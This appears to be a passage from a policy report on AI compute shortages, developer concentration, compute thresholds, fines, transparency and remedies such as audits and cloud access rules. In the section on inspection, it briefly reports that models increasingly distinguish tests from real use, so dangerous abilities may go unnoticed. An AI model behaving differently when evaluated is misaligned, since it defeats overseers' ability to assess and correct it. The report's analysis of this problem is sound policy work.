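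A regulator could start with chip makers' sales records, which would show where the large clusters were, and with cloud companies' reports of which customers used the most compute. It could then question those customers about their models and require an audit before they were allowed more compute. If a shortage left fewer developers, the regulator could give each one more attention. An agency with 60 specialists could assign 12 to each of five developers, or 20 to each of three. That could be a benefit, because specialists who understand frontier models are scarce and expensive.

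Laws can also exempt small developers without missing the largest training runs. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. No small laboratory will cross that threshold of operations by accident, because at the speed assumed earlier, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million H100-hours, which would have cost $163 million at March 2026 rents.

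Much of this case would hold even if the number of developers didn't fall. The supply chain is already concentrated, and frontier sites are easy to spot whether three companies use them or ten. Five developers are also few to supervise, given that the European Central Bank directly oversees more than a hundred banks. Losing two developers would save inspectors some time, but it would also remove two companies that might have noticed problems the inspectors missed.

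Compute thresholds also exclude capable models that need little compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used a seventeenth of California's threshold and less than the 10²⁵ operations at which European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Epoch AI's speculative estimate implies that even GPT-5 used about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would be below California's threshold. A law that applies to companies rather than single models can still cover OpenAI, but a regulator that watched only the biggest clusters would miss developers whose models can do dangerous work.

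### When inspection has no consequences

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. A regulator also has to get inside, understand what it finds, have the legal power to order a change, and be willing to use that power. Consolidation mostly helps with getting inside.

Testing the models is becoming harder in any case. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. It also found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing serious risks in 2025, but that most such efforts remained voluntary. The White House Accord is also voluntary.

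The FTC study shows that a successful inspection can lead to little. The agency had only five companies to question and the legal power to demand their documents, so the number of firms was not the obstacle. It obtained details that the public had never seen. But its staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and a new administration took office within days of publication. The law firm Troutman (2025) considered the report's significance uncertain because the new administration put AI innovation and American dominance first.

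Small fines can weaken a law even when a regulator wants to enforce it. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue every 16 minutes, on average, in the first half of 2026. European law allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, that would be nearly $1 billion at the same rate of revenue.

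Competition has not reliably produced openness either. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about topics such as training data, compute and how people use their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The last edition used different questions and included new companies, which may explain part of the fall. IBM, which is not among the compute leaders, scored 95, while xAI scored 14. Disclosure thus appears to have declined before the 2026 shortage, while many developers were competing. Developers may keep secrets because they have many rivals who could copy them, so losing a few of those rivals would not necessarily make them more secretive.

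### How experts compare racing with concentrated power

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. They defined a catastrophe as an outcome such as more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or rights.

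| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe if practices continue | 95% interval | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive racing | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Centralised power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |

The experts rated the two risks as almost equally serious, and the intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little. They saw a larger difference in how much practical measures would help, expecting them to cut the danger from racing by more than half but the danger from centralised power by only about two-fifths. One wrote that the companies building AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their power hard to reverse. If that is right, accepting more concentrated power in exchange for less racing would leave society worse off, because society has better ways of dealing with racing.

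The survey had no question about how the two risks change with the number of developers, so it cannot establish this. Its category for centralised power also includes the unfair distribution of benefits, and its racing category includes competition between states, which would continue after companies merged. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, so the two rows come from partly different groups. Saeri and colleagues also caution that specialists who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than most, and that experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

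### Remedies during a shortage

Some remedies keep more developers in business, and others supervise those that remain.

| Remedy | What it could do in a shortage | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discriminatory cloud access | Stop suppliers serving the largest customers, or their own AI teams, first | Preserves it, if small orders qualify |
| Capacity reserved for small orders | Guarantee some chips on short contracts | Preserves it, mostly below the frontier |
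| Limits on exclusive contracts | Let developers change suppliers or add new ones | Preserves it, if other suppliers have chips |
| Review of supplier stakes and hiring deals | Prevent mergers in disguise and misuse of rivals' information | Preserves it, but may deter investors |
| Mandatory audits | Reveal dangerous practices at the remaining developers | None, or negative if small firms must pay |
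| Protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | Replace some of the scrutiny lost with rivals and open models | None |

A rule of non-discriminatory access would require cloud companies to offer everyone the same terms. Equal terms could still exclude small laboratories, because only large customers can afford a minimum order of, say, 1,000 chips for a year. The rule would therefore have to cover order sizes, deposits and contract lengths as well as prices. It would also have to cover a cloud company's own AI researchers, or the company could keep its chips for them. If such a rule made suppliers cut every buyer's supply equally, it would prevent the leaders' 15-point gain.

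Cloud companies use long contracts with large customers to finance new data centres, so a strict rule might discourage building and prolong the shortage. Reserving a small part of new capacity would do less damage. If the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 grew to 2.6 times that number in a year, 1 percent of the addition would be about 256,000. That is enough for 128 simultaneous training runs the size of Kimi K2.5's, although developers would need much of it for experiments, and it would not help create another developer the size of OpenAI.

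Limits on exclusivity would help a developer with one powerful supplier, but only if another supplier had chips to spare. Regulators could combine these limits with a right to sublet, so that developers with surplus capacity could pass it on without the cloud company's permission. Reviewing deals like Microsoft's with Inflection as mergers could stop large companies from using them to absorb rivals. But a laboratory that had run out of money might then close, and its researchers would probably join the same large companies.

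Audits work with any number of developers, and they become more important as competitors disappear. But they can also make competitors disappear faster, because an audit adds a fixed cost. A $10 million audit would be about 0.02 percent of OpenAI's expected compute spending for 2026, but slightly more than the estimated cost of Kimi K2.5's final training run. Exempting small developers avoids this problem but leaves some capable open-weight models unaudited.

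Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring developers to pass an audit to get large amounts of compute, with cloud companies enforcing the requirement. They warn that cloud companies should not decide who passes, because those companies profit from granting access. A cloud company that owned part of the developer would have a further reason to be lenient, and one that competed with the developer might be too strict. A public regulator would have to make the decision, and Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting its powers through court review, internal inspectors and protection for whistleblowers. Without such limits, the government, or companies with influence over it, could use control over scarce compute to choose which developers survive.
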